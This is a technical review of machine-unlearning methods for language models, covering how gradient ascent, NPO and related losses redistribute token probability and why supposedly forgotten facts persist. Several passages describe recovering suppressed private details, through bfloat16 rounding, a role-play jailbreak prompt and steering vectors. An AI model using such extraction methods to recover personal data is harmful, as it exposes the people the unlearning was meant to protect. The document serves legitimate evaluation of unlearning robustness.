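### The seesaw in Llama 2

When asked for the email address of the author Isabella Marquez, the original Llama model gave it in a full sentence. The NPO model gave only the address, with one letter wrong ("futuromail" instead of "futuramail"). The GA model repeated "at" 128 times, the length limit.

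The original model had several likely candidates, and its second most likely token became the NPO model's top token. If these were candidates for the first token of the answer, that token was probably the beginning of the bare address. The private detail would then have survived because the NPO model switched to another way of starting the same answer. In the GA model, the probability had moved to seemingly random tokens.

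Xu and colleagues call this the probability seesaw and divide it into two stages. Training first lowers the probability of the top token, and the runner-up becomes the most likely token. Further training lowers the runner-up's probability as well, and probability spreads over random tokens.

The order of these stages is an inference, because the early-stage example comes from the NPO model and the late-stage example from the GA model. Li and colleagues provide better evidence for the order, since they recorded likely alternatives gaining probability and then collapsing within single GA runs. The email answer is also unusual for this NPO model, whose answers to forget questions averaged 1.11 out of 5 for fluency. When asked how fans could contact another author, Priya Gupta, the model repeated "at" just as the GA model did.

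The loss at a single position also isn't enough to explain the late stage. GA has no term that lowers a runner-up's logit at that position, and the softmax gradient raises it. But the pieces of Marquez's address are target tokens later in the memorized sentence, after "via email at", and GA lowers their logits there. Because positions share parameters, those updates could also lower the same logits, by a smaller amount, at the start of the answer.

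### The single peak in Gemma

The original Gemma model gave most of its probability to one token. Xu and colleagues report that unlearning spread the probability more uniformly over random tokens. When asked for the same email address, the GA model produced a mixture of "myſelf", with an old-fashioned long s, and "avoient", an old French spelling. The NPO model repeated the French word "profonde".

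A sharply peaked distribution becomes flat under GA only if many competitors were almost equally likely at the start. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.998 and its three competitors have 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0005. If small GA steps on the logits continue until the target has 0.5, the leading competitor ends up with about 0.45 and the other two with less than 0.03 each. The leading competitor starts only twice as likely as each of the others, but the target's logit has to fall far, and the gap between the competitors grows as it falls. Even with many such competitors, words like "myſelf" would hardly have been among the plausible answers to a question about an email address.

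The repeated words also suggest that the distribution did not stay flat. Xu and colleagues sampled each token from the five most likely ones, and the NPO model produced "profonde" at least eight times in a row. If the five candidates had been equally likely throughout, the chance of producing the same word eight times in a row would have been about 1 in 78,000. The word probably became much more likely than the other candidates once it had appeared in the context.

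Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the number of peaks each started with, but training strength is another possible cause. Gemma's learning rate was 0.0003 for NPO, 60 times Llama's, and for GA it was twice Llama's.

### Fluent and broken answers

To measure forgetting, Xu and colleagues extracted the key details from each reference answer, such as names and addresses. They counted an answer as forgotten if it contained less than 30 percent of these details, or if a second language model classified it as contradicting the reference. The forgetting rate is the share of answers counted as forgotten, so a model that produces only gibberish scores 100 percent. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5.

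The table shows the results for Llama 2 on the forget questions, without SURE:

| Training | Learning rate | Forgetting rate | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.02 | 8.60 | 4.90 |
| GA, ordinary retain loss | 0.000005 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| GA, KL retain term | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 43.71 | 1.20 |
| NPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| NPO, KL retain term | 0.000005 | 0.82 | 27.08 | 4.65 |

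Only NPO with the KL term stayed fluent. The KL term may have helped because it keeps the probabilities of all tokens on the retain texts close to their original values, whereas the ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token. However, this run had half the learning rate of NPO with the ordinary retain loss. When Xu and colleagues added SURE and doubled the learning rate, NPO with the KL term also collapsed, to a fluency of 1.01.

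The comparison is fairer on Gemma, because all its NPO runs used the same learning rate. Without SURE, fluency was 2.03 with the KL term and 1.85 with the ordinary retain loss, so the choice of retain term made little difference there.

### Why repetition has low perplexity

Perplexity here is measured on the model's generated text, not on the reference answer. Under GA, the two perplexities can move in opposite directions. Tian and colleagues measured perplexity on KnowUnDo's reference answers and found that GA raised it. A model that repeats "at" gives the reference answer a very low probability, but its own output is very easy to predict and so has low perplexity.

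If the first "at" has a probability of one in a million, but each of the next 127 has a probability of 0.92 once the repetition is under way, the perplexity of the whole answer is 1.21. Averaging over 128 tokens almost hides the improbable first word. For Priya Gupta's contact details, the GA model's string of "at" had a perplexity of 1.22, while the original model's correct and fluent answer had a perplexity of 7.43.

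Xu and colleagues describe perplexity as the model's confidence in its own output, but their figures do not fit this description well. The original model had memorized the answers, so its perplexity on them should have been close to 1, not 8.60. Several Gemma runs have values above $10^{13}$, although a token sampled from a model's top five of about 256,000 can hardly be that unlikely under that same model. A different model may have scored the answers, or the scoring may have left out the question. The explanation for repetition holds in either case, because almost any language model would assign a high probability to another "at" after a hundred of them.

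Broken text can have either high or low perplexity. Gemma's GA run with the ordinary retain loss had a perplexity above one million and a fluency of 1.15. With the KL term, perplexity was 12.34, close to the original model's 9.97, but fluency was only 1.04.

### Where the repeated word appears

The "at" model is a useful test of the count derivation proposed for "always". If the derivation is right, the expected count of "at" in the forget text should have been higher than its actual count, and its logit should have risen in every context. The retain term should also have kept "at" from taking over answers to both forget and retain questions.

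The results contradict these predictions in several ways. KnowUnDo's private answers often contain "at", as in "via email at" and "resides at", so the actual count of "at" is probably high, and its expected count would have to be even higher to fit the predictions. The GA model also repeated "at" on a retain question about Marco Rossi's awards, after beginning normally with "Besides the". But it solved 18.6 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 19.0 percent before unlearning. Solving these problems requires writing out an answer, so the model cannot have been simply repeating "at" there.

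The damage seems to have been confined mostly to questions about authors, and an analysis of the connections between parts of the network fits this. When Xu and colleagues kept only the strongest connections, none remained in the original model, while the GA and NPO models still had some tied to the form of the question, such as "How does … background …?" They conclude that training made these models react to question patterns, not just to particular authors.

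The repeated token also depends on the training data. The same Llama model, unlearned on TOFU, repeated "$?" after GA and line breaks after NPO. The original model's output head alone therefore cannot determine which token the model repeats.

### How the logit lens works

Each layer of a language model adds a change to the hidden state it receives. If $F_j$ is the change added after layer $j$, the last hidden state is

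$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero, as if the model stopped at layer $\ell$, and applies the output head to what is left. In the notation of *LLM Microscope* (2025), the resulting logits are

$$z_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

where $W_U$ is the output head. (Most models also rescale the hidden state first.) *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes the result as an early version of the next-token prediction, which each later layer updates.

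*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lens is informative in about the last third of the layers but often gives gibberish in the early ones. An early hidden state may hold information, such as a word's position, in directions that the output head does not turn into logits.

The tuned lens reduces this problem by first passing the hidden state through a small learned transformation. Each layer has its own transformation, trained to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced the method, found that the plain logit lens favours some vocabulary items over others until the end of the network and works poorly on several open models. However, a small check on 100 prompts in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found little difference between the lenses. Xu and colleagues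 cite the tuned-lens paper but do not say which lens they used.

### From "address" to "at"

Xu and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to the prompt "The mailing address for Carlos Rivera is". In the original model, the top tokens across layers included general words such as "address" and "location", as well as "Colomb", part of the answer (Rivera's invented address is in Bogota, Colombia). In the NPO model, "address" was still a top token before layer 20, but "at" dominated from layer 20 to the end of the 32-layer network.

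The unlearned model's hidden states still favoured a relevant word, "address", in more than half of the network's layers. But "address" is in the prompt, and a model that had never seen Carlos Rivera's details would probably favour it too, so the result is evidence that the model still processes the question but not that it has retained the answer.

The absence of "Colomb" does not prove that unlearning removed the address either. The lens detects only information that the output head, or the learned transformation, turns into the right token. The model could still encode the address in another direction that later layers would normally convert into words.

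The switch at layer 20 also does not show that unlearning changed the weights there. A small change in an early layer could alter the hidden state in a way that only later layers turn into "at". To locate the change, researchers could put the original model's last 12 layers on top of the unlearned model's first 20. If "at" disappeared, the changes in the later layers would be necessary for that prediction.

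Xu and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one. It fell gradually in the original model but changed abruptly in the GA and NPO models, which they take as a sign that these models could no longer refine information step by step. The abrupt change may just reflect the switch to "at". If the final layer gives "at" nearly all the probability, the divergence depends mainly on how little probability the earlier layer gives it, so the divergence must drop sharply wherever "at" becomes the dominant prediction.

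### Which weights changed

Xu and colleagues trained their models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices, called adapters, that are added to some of them. They report the adapters' rank (8), scaling factor (16) and dropout rate (0.1), but not which of the model's matrices received adapters. Ecosyste.ms's copy of the project's README does not list these matrices either, but it names the script for the GA and NPO runs, and that script should contain the setting.

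Developers often leave the output head without an adapter. If Xu and colleagues did so, every token's vector $w_v$ stayed the same, and a change $\Delta h$ in the last hidden state produced all the logit changes:

$$\Delta z_v = w_v \cdot \Delta h$$

The count derivation relies on updates to the output head, so it would then not apply directly to this model. "At" would have risen because hidden states moved towards its vector. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so training could not have adjusted every logit independently.

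### Rounding brings an address back

The strongest evidence that the unlearned models still encoded private details comes from a test in which Xu and colleagues switched the models' weights from float16 to bfloat16. Both formats use 16 bits per number, but bfloat16 covers a wider range of values and rounds eight times more coarsely.

| Model | Forgetting rate in float16 | Forgetting rate in bfloat16 | Relative drop |
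|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.93 | 0.84 | 9.7% |
| NPO | 0.88 | 0.72 | 18.2% |

One prompt was "Sven Eriksson resides at". In float16, the GA model repeated "at" 128 times, and the NPO model mixed "at" with scattered numbers and "Stockholm". In bfloat16, both models gave the address, 77 Frost Street, Stockholm. Rounding to bfloat16 could not have added this information, so the weights must still have encoded the address, which GA and NPO had only suppressed.

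A role-play prompt designed to get around a model's safety training had a smaller effect. It lowered the forgetting rate from 1.00 to 0.95 for GA and from 0.99 to 0.90 for NPO. With this prompt, the NPO model gave Priya Gupta's correct email address, including a domain name that was not in the question.

Xu and colleagues conclude that GA and NPO rely on fine-grained weight adjustments. Rounding could undo such adjustments. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, compared with 0.000015 in float16. If the original weight is a bfloat16 value and unlearning changes it by 0.00005, the change survives in float16 but disappears in bfloat16. The README lists a merging step before evaluation, which suggests that the adapters were part of the main weights by then and were rounded with them.

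The margins may also have been small, so a slight disturbance could change the output. The sampling settings can keep a close competitor from appearing. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates differences between probabilities, and then kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90 percent of the probability. If "at" and "77" are the only serious candidates, "77" is excluded whenever its logit is more than about 1.5 below that of "at". Narrowing the gap from 2 to 1 would therefore raise its chance of being sampled from zero to 19 percent. Once the model produces "77", the rest of the memorized address can follow.

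Such a small gap would be much smaller than the average of 75 that Yin and colleagues measured in their collapsed GA model. To test whether small margins or erased updates explain the leak, researchers could measure the margins in float16 and then add random noise about as large as the rounding errors to the weights. If the noise also brought back the addresses, small margins would be enough to explain the leak. If only rounding brought them back, it probably did so by undoing part of the unlearning.

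## The output head: which tokens gain and what the change costs

When training changes the last hidden state, tokens with similar vectors in the output head gain or lose probability together. The single-position model of GA omits this effect because it holds the hidden state fixed. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) let the hidden state change and proved, for preference training on one-token answers, that the token vectors determine where the probability goes.

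### Preferring "No" and getting "Yes"

Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, each a statement to agree or disagree with in one word. DPO only requires the gap between the preferred and rejected tokens to grow, so both can lose probability. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts, and some of the tokens that gained probability.

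| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Same meaning, gained | Other meaning, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | "Yes", "yes" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" | none listed |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

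Their theorem treats the last hidden state as a vector that training can change freely, along with the output head, and assumes very small steps. For any token $v$ other than the preferred and the rejected one,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_v = g\left[w_v\cdot(w_+ - w_-) + c\right]$$

where $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, $g$ is positive, and $c$ is the same for every such $v$. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose vectors align best with the difference $w_+ - w_-$. "No" and "Never" both express negation, so the subtraction may cancel much of that shared meaning. The remaining direction can favour "Yes", which resembles "No" as a one-word reply.

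A companion theorem shows that the preferred token loses more probability when its vector has a larger dot product with the rejected token's vector, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

These effects occur only if the hidden state changes. Razin and colleagues also proved that if it stays fixed, the preferred token never loses probability. Ren and Sutherland had proposed squeezing to explain why preferred answers become less likely under DPO. The proof rules out that explanation for one prompt with one-token answers, because the upward push on the preferred token cancels the squeezing. GA has no preferred token, so Ren and Sutherland's squeezing result still holds for it.

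### The version for gradient ascent

The same model gives a formula for GA. What follows is a derivation, not a published theorem. Let $a$ be the average of the competing tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

$$a = \frac{1}{1-p_y}\sum_{v\neq y} p_v w_v$$

A small GA step with learning rate $\eta$ then moves the hidden state by

$$\Delta h = \eta\,(1-p_y)(a - w_y)$$

The average competitor takes the place of DPO's preferred token. Adding the output-head update from the single-position model gives the change in a competitor's logit:

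$$\Delta z_i \approx \eta\left[p_i\lVert h\rVert^2 + (1-p_y)\,w_i\cdot(a - w_y)\right]$$

The first term produces squeezing and favours tokens that are already likely. The second term favours tokens whose vectors are more similar to the other competitors' vectors than to the target's, so a close synonym of the target can lose probability along with it.

In this example with invented two-number vectors, the two terms act in opposite directions. The hidden state is (1, 0), so each token's logit is the first number of its vector. Changes are per unit of $\eta$.

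| Token | Vector | Probability | Change from output head | Change from hidden state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Historical" (target) | (2.5, 2) | 0.60 | −0.40 | −1.81 | −2.21 |
| "period" | (1.6, 2) | 0.25 | +0.25 | −1.34 | −1.09 |
| "Romance" | (0.7, 1) | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.62 | −0.52 |
| "the" | (0, −1) | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.30 |

If only the output head changed, "period" would gain fastest. When the hidden state also changes, all three competitors still gain probability, but the log-probability of "the" rises about 3.5 times as fast as that of "period".

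The relative size of the two terms depends on the lengths of the hidden state and the token vectors. If the output head is frozen, as it often is in LoRA runs, only the second term remains.

### How far the hidden state must move

Whether a competitor can overtake the target also depends on how far the hidden state has to travel. This too is a derivation, and it assumes a frozen output head. If the target $y$ leads a competitor $s$ by the margin $M = (w_y - w_s)\cdot h$, then $s$ draws level once

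$$(w_s - w_y)\cdot\Delta h = M$$

A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$\lVert\Delta h\rVert \ge \frac{M}{\lVert w_s - w_y\rVert}$$

The shortest sufficient move goes straight along the line from the target's vector to the competitor's.

Suppose a related word trails the target by a margin of 4 and its vector is at distance 1 from the target's. It needs a move of at least 4 to tie with the target. A generic word trails by 8, but its vector is at distance 4, so a move of 2 is enough. That move changes the related word's margin by at most 2, so the related word still trails the target by at least 2.

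Promoting a synonym can therefore require a large change in the hidden state, even if the model already considers the synonym likely, because its vector is so close to the target's that almost any change affects both words alike. An unrelated word requires a small change only if its margin is small relative to its vector's distance from the target's. With a margin of 16 instead of 8, the generic word would require a change of 4, the same as the synonym.

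### Gradient ascent can take the longer route

GA moves the hidden state towards the average of the competitors' vectors, weighted by probability, even when a shorter move exists. In the example, the related word starts with 98 percent of the two competitors' combined probability, so the hidden state first moves almost straight towards that word's vector.

The outcome depends on the angle between two directions, from the target's vector to the related word's and from the target's vector to the generic word's. If the angle is less than about 80 degrees, moving towards the related word raises the generic word's logit more than the related word's, because the generic word's vector is so much further from the target's. The generic word therefore gains on the related word from the first step. As its probability grows, the average shifts towards its vector, and it eventually overtakes the related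 word.

If the angle is larger, the related word ends up with the higher probability, and GA takes a route of length 4 or more although one of length 2 exists. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, which would favour the related word. But token vectors are not random, so researchers would need to measure these angles at the forget positions to learn which case is typical.

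### One shift for many prompts

The calculation changes when training has to lower many targets at once. Suppose 400 answers each need a hidden-state move of length 4. If each move had its own parameters, the total distance would be $\sqrt{400}\times 4 = 80$. Now suppose training can add one vector to every hidden state, and that in some direction the generic word's vector exceeds every target's by at least 2. If each target leads the generic word by 8, a shift of length 4 in that direction closes the gap for all 400.

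This derivation compares two extremes. Real edits share some parameters, so separate changes would cost less than 80. A retain term would also penalize a shift applied everywhere.

GA's gradient favours shared shifts because contributions from different positions add up. For a single vector added to all hidden states, one step is proportional to

$$\sum_v (P_v - n_v)\,w_v$$

where $P_v$ and $n_v$ are the expected and actual counts from the explanation of the repeated "always". With a frozen output head, a token can therefore rise in every context because its vector resembles those of other rising tokens, even if its own count difference is negative. This is one way "at" could have taken over on KnowUnDo despite being common in the forget text.

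Razin and colleagues found some support for the assumption that hidden states have a common component. In all three of their models, the last hidden states of every pair of prompts from one part of their dataset had a positive dot product. However, they did not study unlearning, and a positive dot product is little evidence of how large the common component is.

### Grafting a hidden state

The derivations cover only the last hidden state, but the answer may already be fixed many layers earlier. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TULIP* with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned one on all of TOFU and the other on TOFU without 5 percent of its authors, so the second had never seen the facts about those authors. They gave both models the same forget question and the same beginning of the answer. At one layer, they replaced the second model's hidden state at the last position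 with the first model's, then let the second model finish the computation.

The second model predicted 61 percent of the answer tokens correctly without the graft and all of them with it. A model can predict much of a TOFU answer without having learned about the author, because much of the answer consists of ordinary words and details repeated from the question.

Grafts worked at intermediate layers as well as at the last one, so the hidden state at those intermediate layers already determined the next token. The perfect score at the last layer is weak evidence on its own, because only the output head and a rescaling step remain, and a graft there should succeed almost automatically. Kim and colleagues define the boundary as the earliest layer from which every later graft succeeds, and found that it varied widely from token to token.

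In most earlier experiments of this kind, the receiving model knew the fact or might have known it, so its later layers could have supplied the answer. Here the later layers could not have supplied it, so they turn the hidden state into words without needing to store the fact.

The grafted hidden states come from the model before unlearning, so the experiment shows where answers form, but not whether GA or NPO disrupts that process or only changes what happens after the answer forms.

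A second experiment is more relevant to GA and NPO. The boundary can be estimated without a retrained model by using the logit lens to find the layer from which the target stays the top prediction. Kim and colleagues applied the GradDiff and NPO losses at this layer instead of at the output, so the forget loss no longer directly changed the layers after it. Utility here is the average ROUGE-L on the retain set, real authors and world facts.

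| Method | Utility, loss at output | Utility, loss at boundary | Forget quality, loss at output | Forget quality, loss at boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The retrained model's utility was 0.943, so moving the loss removed nearly all the measured damage. This suggests that much of the damage from the ordinary losses comes from changes to the later layers, which every answer uses. However, each method was run only once. The move may also have weakened the losses, although forget quality improved, with GradDiff's remaining very poor.

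### Respelled names and plausible guesses

Kim and colleagues also print a few answers in which competing tokens replaced the original ones, some closely related to the originals and some less so. One question asked for the name of an author born in Karachi, and the correct answer was "Hina Ameen". The NPO model answered "HinaAmeen" and the GradDiff model "Hinaameer Ameen". The NPO answer only drops the space from the correct name, which is similar to the change from "No" to " No", with a leading space, in the DPO experiments.

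For an author born in Tokyo, the correct name was Takashi Nakamura, whose parents the GA model had described with "always". NPO produced "Hiroshi Saito", the same name the retrained model gave. The probability seems to have gone to the name that would have been likely if the model had never been trained on Nakamura's entry. GradDiff produced a different Japanese name, "Tsukasa Hojoki".

The same NPO setup on the same model left one name almost intact and replaced another with a plausible guess. The margins and distances at each position could explain the difference, but Kim and colleagues do not report them, and both names are selected examples.

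### Late changes and a common direction

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, looked for the layers that unlearning changes. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned models on it, and made them unlearn 1 percent of its fictional authors. They compared the hidden state at the end of each question before and after unlearning. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the two states pointed in nearly the same direction through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late ones.

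The last layers encode the token that the model is about to produce, so any method that changes the first word of the answer must change the hidden state there. The similarity in the earlier layers is more informative, but it was only partial. For the Chinese questions, a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states separated those from before unlearning from those after it as early as layer 10.

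In addition, their main method was DPO rather than GA or NPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, which directs the lost probability toward that answer. A common late change could therefore simply be the model learning to refuse.

Xiang and colleagues tested whether unlearning different authors changes hidden states in a common direction. They made a second copy of the fine-tuned model unlearn a different group of authors, averaged the resulting change in hidden states at each layer, and subtracted that average from the first unlearned model's hidden states while it answered questions. Because the average came from unlearning other authors, it could not supply the missing facts. Subtracting it over three consecutive layers recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and about 90 percent in Gemma 2 9B, while random vectors of the same size recovered much less.

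This is good evidence that unlearning different facts can move hidden states in a similar direction, as a shared shift would. Xiang and colleagues report the same pattern for GA and NPO in additional experiments. They chose the vector's strength on the forget questions themselves, so the figures estimate the most an attacker could recover.

However, unlearning did not shift outputs equally across prompts. A model fine-tuned in English scored 93 percent on the forget questions. Unlearning in English lowered this by 90 points, but unlearning the same facts in Chinese lowered the English score by only 7. The shift may have the same direction for many prompts but vary in strength, which would also explain how a model can repeat "at" in answers about authors and still solve mathematics problems.

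### What the output head leaves unread

Training can make one competitor overtake the target by changing the hidden state along only one direction, $w_s - w_y$. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, it can stay the same along the other 4,095 directions, which may still encode the answer.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, make a related argument with information theory. If every token's vector has the same dot product with some direction, moving the hidden state along it changes all logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far a direction is from this ideal, and let $\mu_S$ be the average position along it for the sensitive information $S$. The information about $S$ in the next token $Z$, given the context $C$, then satisfies

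$$I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The amount of information in the hidden state has a lower bound that does not depend on the output head. A model can therefore keep information in its hidden state while revealing almost none of it through its output.

The theorem shows that this is possible, but it does not prove that GA or NPO does it. It also assumes that the sensitive information affects the hidden state only along the chosen direction. A real output head has far more tokens than dimensions, so it may have no perfectly invisible direction, although it could have some that are nearly invisible.

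Reisizadeh and colleagues then checked whether real models still encode answers they no longer output. For each layer, they trained a new output head on 80 percent of the forget questions and tested it on the rest. After NPO on MUSE's news articles, Llama 2 7B gave 2004 instead of 2005 as the year of Elton John's stag party. The new head recovered the correct year from layer 28, three layers before the last, so the hidden state there apparently still encoded it.

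The new heads also recovered more than the models' own outputs did on TOFU and on questions about hazardous biology. GradDiff was tested on the news and biology tasks but not on TOFU, where the tests used NPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

Training the new output head on 80 percent of the forget questions seriously complicates the result. The head has millions of parameters and could learn common answers, or their usual phrasing, from those questions. Researchers could estimate this effect by training the same kind of head on a retrained model's hidden states. The TOFU result also leaves little room for a difference, because the original model's output scored only 26.7 on the leakage measure before unlearning and 18.6 after NPO.

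### Is redistribution the cheapest move?

The theorems by Ren and Sutherland and by Razin and colleagues concern which tokens gain probability, and the distance bound gives the smallest last-layer change that lets a competing token outrank the original. These results suggest that unlearning fails because GA and NPO redistribute probability, which requires a smaller change than removing the fact. That explanation is only partly proven, since none of the results compares redistribution with removal.

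The experiments are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it. A small disturbance such as rounding to bfloat16 can bring back an address, a single direction can restore half the lost answers, and a new output head can recover a year that the model no longer gives. These results would follow if training had made a small change late in the network and left the fact in place. They would also follow if removing the fact were just as easy, but the gradient happened to lead to the late change instead.

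Which solution is "cheapest" also depends on what is measured. The derivations measure distance in the last hidden state, whereas training changes the weights. If the measure is damage to the rest of the model, the GradDiff and NPO runs by Kim and colleagues are evidence against the claim. Applying the losses at the boundary did less damage and improved forget quality, so training with the ordinary losses had not reached the cheapest solution by that measure.

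None of the experiments described here measured how far the weights would have to move to remove a fact, or whether the winning tokens had the lowest ratio of margin to distance. Researchers could calculate that ratio for likely competitors in the original model, run GA with a frozen output head, and check which competitor wins. They could also repeat the grafting experiment with hidden states from a GA-trained model. If the retrained model gave the forgotten answer from a middle-layer graft, GA would have left intact how the model forms the answer and suppressed it only in later layers. If the graft failed, the change would have begun earlier, though the fact could still be encoded in a form that the retrained model's later layers cannot use.

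## Losses that decide where the probability goes

GA and NPO lower the target token's probability, but the softmax and the shared weights determine which tokens gain. Several later losses specify those tokens. If uncontrolled redistribution causes the paraphrases and the repeated words, specifying which tokens gain should reduce both. However, comparing these losses with GA and NPO does not isolate that effect, because most of them also change how strongly training pushes on the target and when it stops.

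### Promoting the runner-up

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, give the lost probability to the most likely competitor. With $y$ for the target and $m$ for that competitor, their inverted hinge loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}} = 1 + p_y - p_m$$

The loss approaches zero, its lower bound, as the runner-up takes all the probability. Differentiating it through the softmax gives these changes for a step of size $s$:

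$$\Delta z_y = -s\,p_y(1 - p_y + p_m), \quad \Delta z_m = s\,p_m(1 + p_y - p_m), \quad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i(p_y - p_m)$$

The last formula covers all other tokens. Their logits rise while the target leads and fall once the runner-up has overtaken it. (The gradient that Cha and colleagues print for these tokens contains an extra −1, which would make them rise throughout, but their description of the loss agrees with the formula here.)

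The loss is designed to strengthen the squeezing effect. In the four-token example, "Historical" falls by 0.39, almost the same as under GA, but "Romance" rises by 0.34 instead of 0.25, and "Science" by only 0.035 instead of 0.10. After one step, "Romance" has a probability of 0.385, compared with 0.362 under GA.

Cha and colleagues object that GA boosts tokens across a large vocabulary, including irrelevant ones. This is a minor problem at a single position, because GA barely boosts unlikely tokens.

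The inverted hinge loss also lowers the target's logit less as the target's probability approaches zero. If the target has a probability of 0.01 and the most likely other token has 0.90, the target's logit falls by 0.019 per unit of step size, compared with 0.99 under GA. Any improvement over GA could come from these smaller updates rather than from the choice of which token receives the probability.

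When Cha and colleagues made GPT-Neo 125M unlearn 32 text sequences, GradDiff with LoRA adapters did not forget enough within 20 passes through the data, and longer or faster training damaged the model's reasoning and dialogue. The inverted hinge loss with ordinary adapters needed many steps. Their full method combines this loss with adapters that start from the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, and it did about as well as GradDiff applied to all the weights.

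### Sharing the probability in proportion

*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROD, which constructs a complete replacement distribution for each position. PROD takes the original model's probabilities, sets the target token's to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. This is the proportional sharing that Zhai and colleagues attributed to GA. PROD then keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens that together hold at least 80 percent of the probability, rescales again, and trains the model towards the resulting distribution with cross-entropy.

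In the four-token example, removing "Historical" leaves "Romance" with 0.625, "Science" with 0.25 and "the" with 0.125. "Romance" and "Science" together pass 80 percent, so "the" drops out, and the final distribution gives "Romance" 0.714 and "Science" 0.286. If $q_v$ is the probability of token $v$ in this distribution, a training step changes its logit by

$$\Delta z_v = s\,(q_v - p_v)$$

PROD's updates shrink to zero as the model matches the distribution it is trained toward, whereas GA has no such stopping point. But PROD can also move all the probability to one competing token. This happens when a single token holds at least 80 percent of the probability left after removing the target, because PROD's cutoff then removes all the others. In that case, PROD has the same goal as the inverted hinge loss.

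Jiang and colleagues construct the distribution once, from the model before unlearning. They found that if they kept rebuilding it from the changing model, the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token. The softmax suggests why. Without the 80 percent cut, rebuilding gives $q_i = p_i/(1-p_y)$ for each competitor, and the update becomes

$$\Delta z_y = -s\,p_y, \qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i\,\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$$

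This is exactly the unlikelihood step, which gives larger increases to competitors that are already more likely. The cut also concentrates probability, because each time the distribution is rebuilt it removes more of the tail, even after the target has gone. If the model matched each distribution before the next cut, the process would stop only when every remaining token had more than 20 percent, which leaves at most four tokens. Shared parameters could then favour a token that survives at many positions. This explanation is a derivation, and the collapse is reported only as a brief observation without figures.

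The main experiments used CodeLlama 7B, a code-generation model. On 100 copyrighted code files, models trained with GA, NPO and two other methods reached about 90 percent on a forgetting score but lost more than 60 percent of their general coding ability. Some of these models produced only line breaks or special markers. With PROD, the forgetting score was similar, but coding ability levelled off at a higher value. The same was true for three other code models of about 7 billion parameters.

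Jiang and colleagues also calculated how often each method beat a rival on forgetting or coding ability without doing worse on the other. On copyrighted files, PROD scored 0.418 and the next best method, GA, scored 0.153. PROD's lead over NPO was much smaller on outdated function calls, the shortest texts to forget, at 0.580 to 0.516. A larger lead on long texts is consistent with damage accumulating over many positions, which PROD would limit because it stops pushing at each position.

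These results provide little evidence about paraphrases of facts. Copyright protects expression and not ideas, so the forgetting score for copyrighted files measures textual similarity. A rewritten program with the same function therefore counts as forgotten.

### Flattening the leading candidates

Zhai and colleagues regard a confident runner-up as a sign of failure. Their method, PALU, tries to leave the model uncertain. At selected positions, Zhai and colleagues take the $K$ tokens with the highest logits in the original model and pull those logits towards a common value $c$:

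$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K}(z_i - c)^2$$

They set $K$ to 5,000 and $c$ to the average of all the current model's logits. Another language model identifies the sensitive phrases, and the loss applies only to the first three tokens of each. The remaining sensitive tokens receive no direct training. A KL term keeps the ordinary words of the answer close to their original probabilities.

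If the 5,000 leading logits all fell to the average and the others stayed still, the token originally ranked 5,001st would almost certainly become the most likely one. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so that token is in the top sixth of the vocabulary, and its logit is almost certainly above average. The fluency score of the unlearned Llama 2 7B fell only from 0.86 to 0.81, which suggests that training stopped well short of this point.

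When forgetting 5 percent of TOFU's authors, PALU preserved general performance better than NPO:

| Model and method | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, NPO | 0.63 | 0.592 |
| Llama 2 7B, PALU | 0.71 | 0.624 |
| Llama 2 7B, retrained | 1.00 | 0.627 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 0.63 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PALU | 0.92 | 0.616 |
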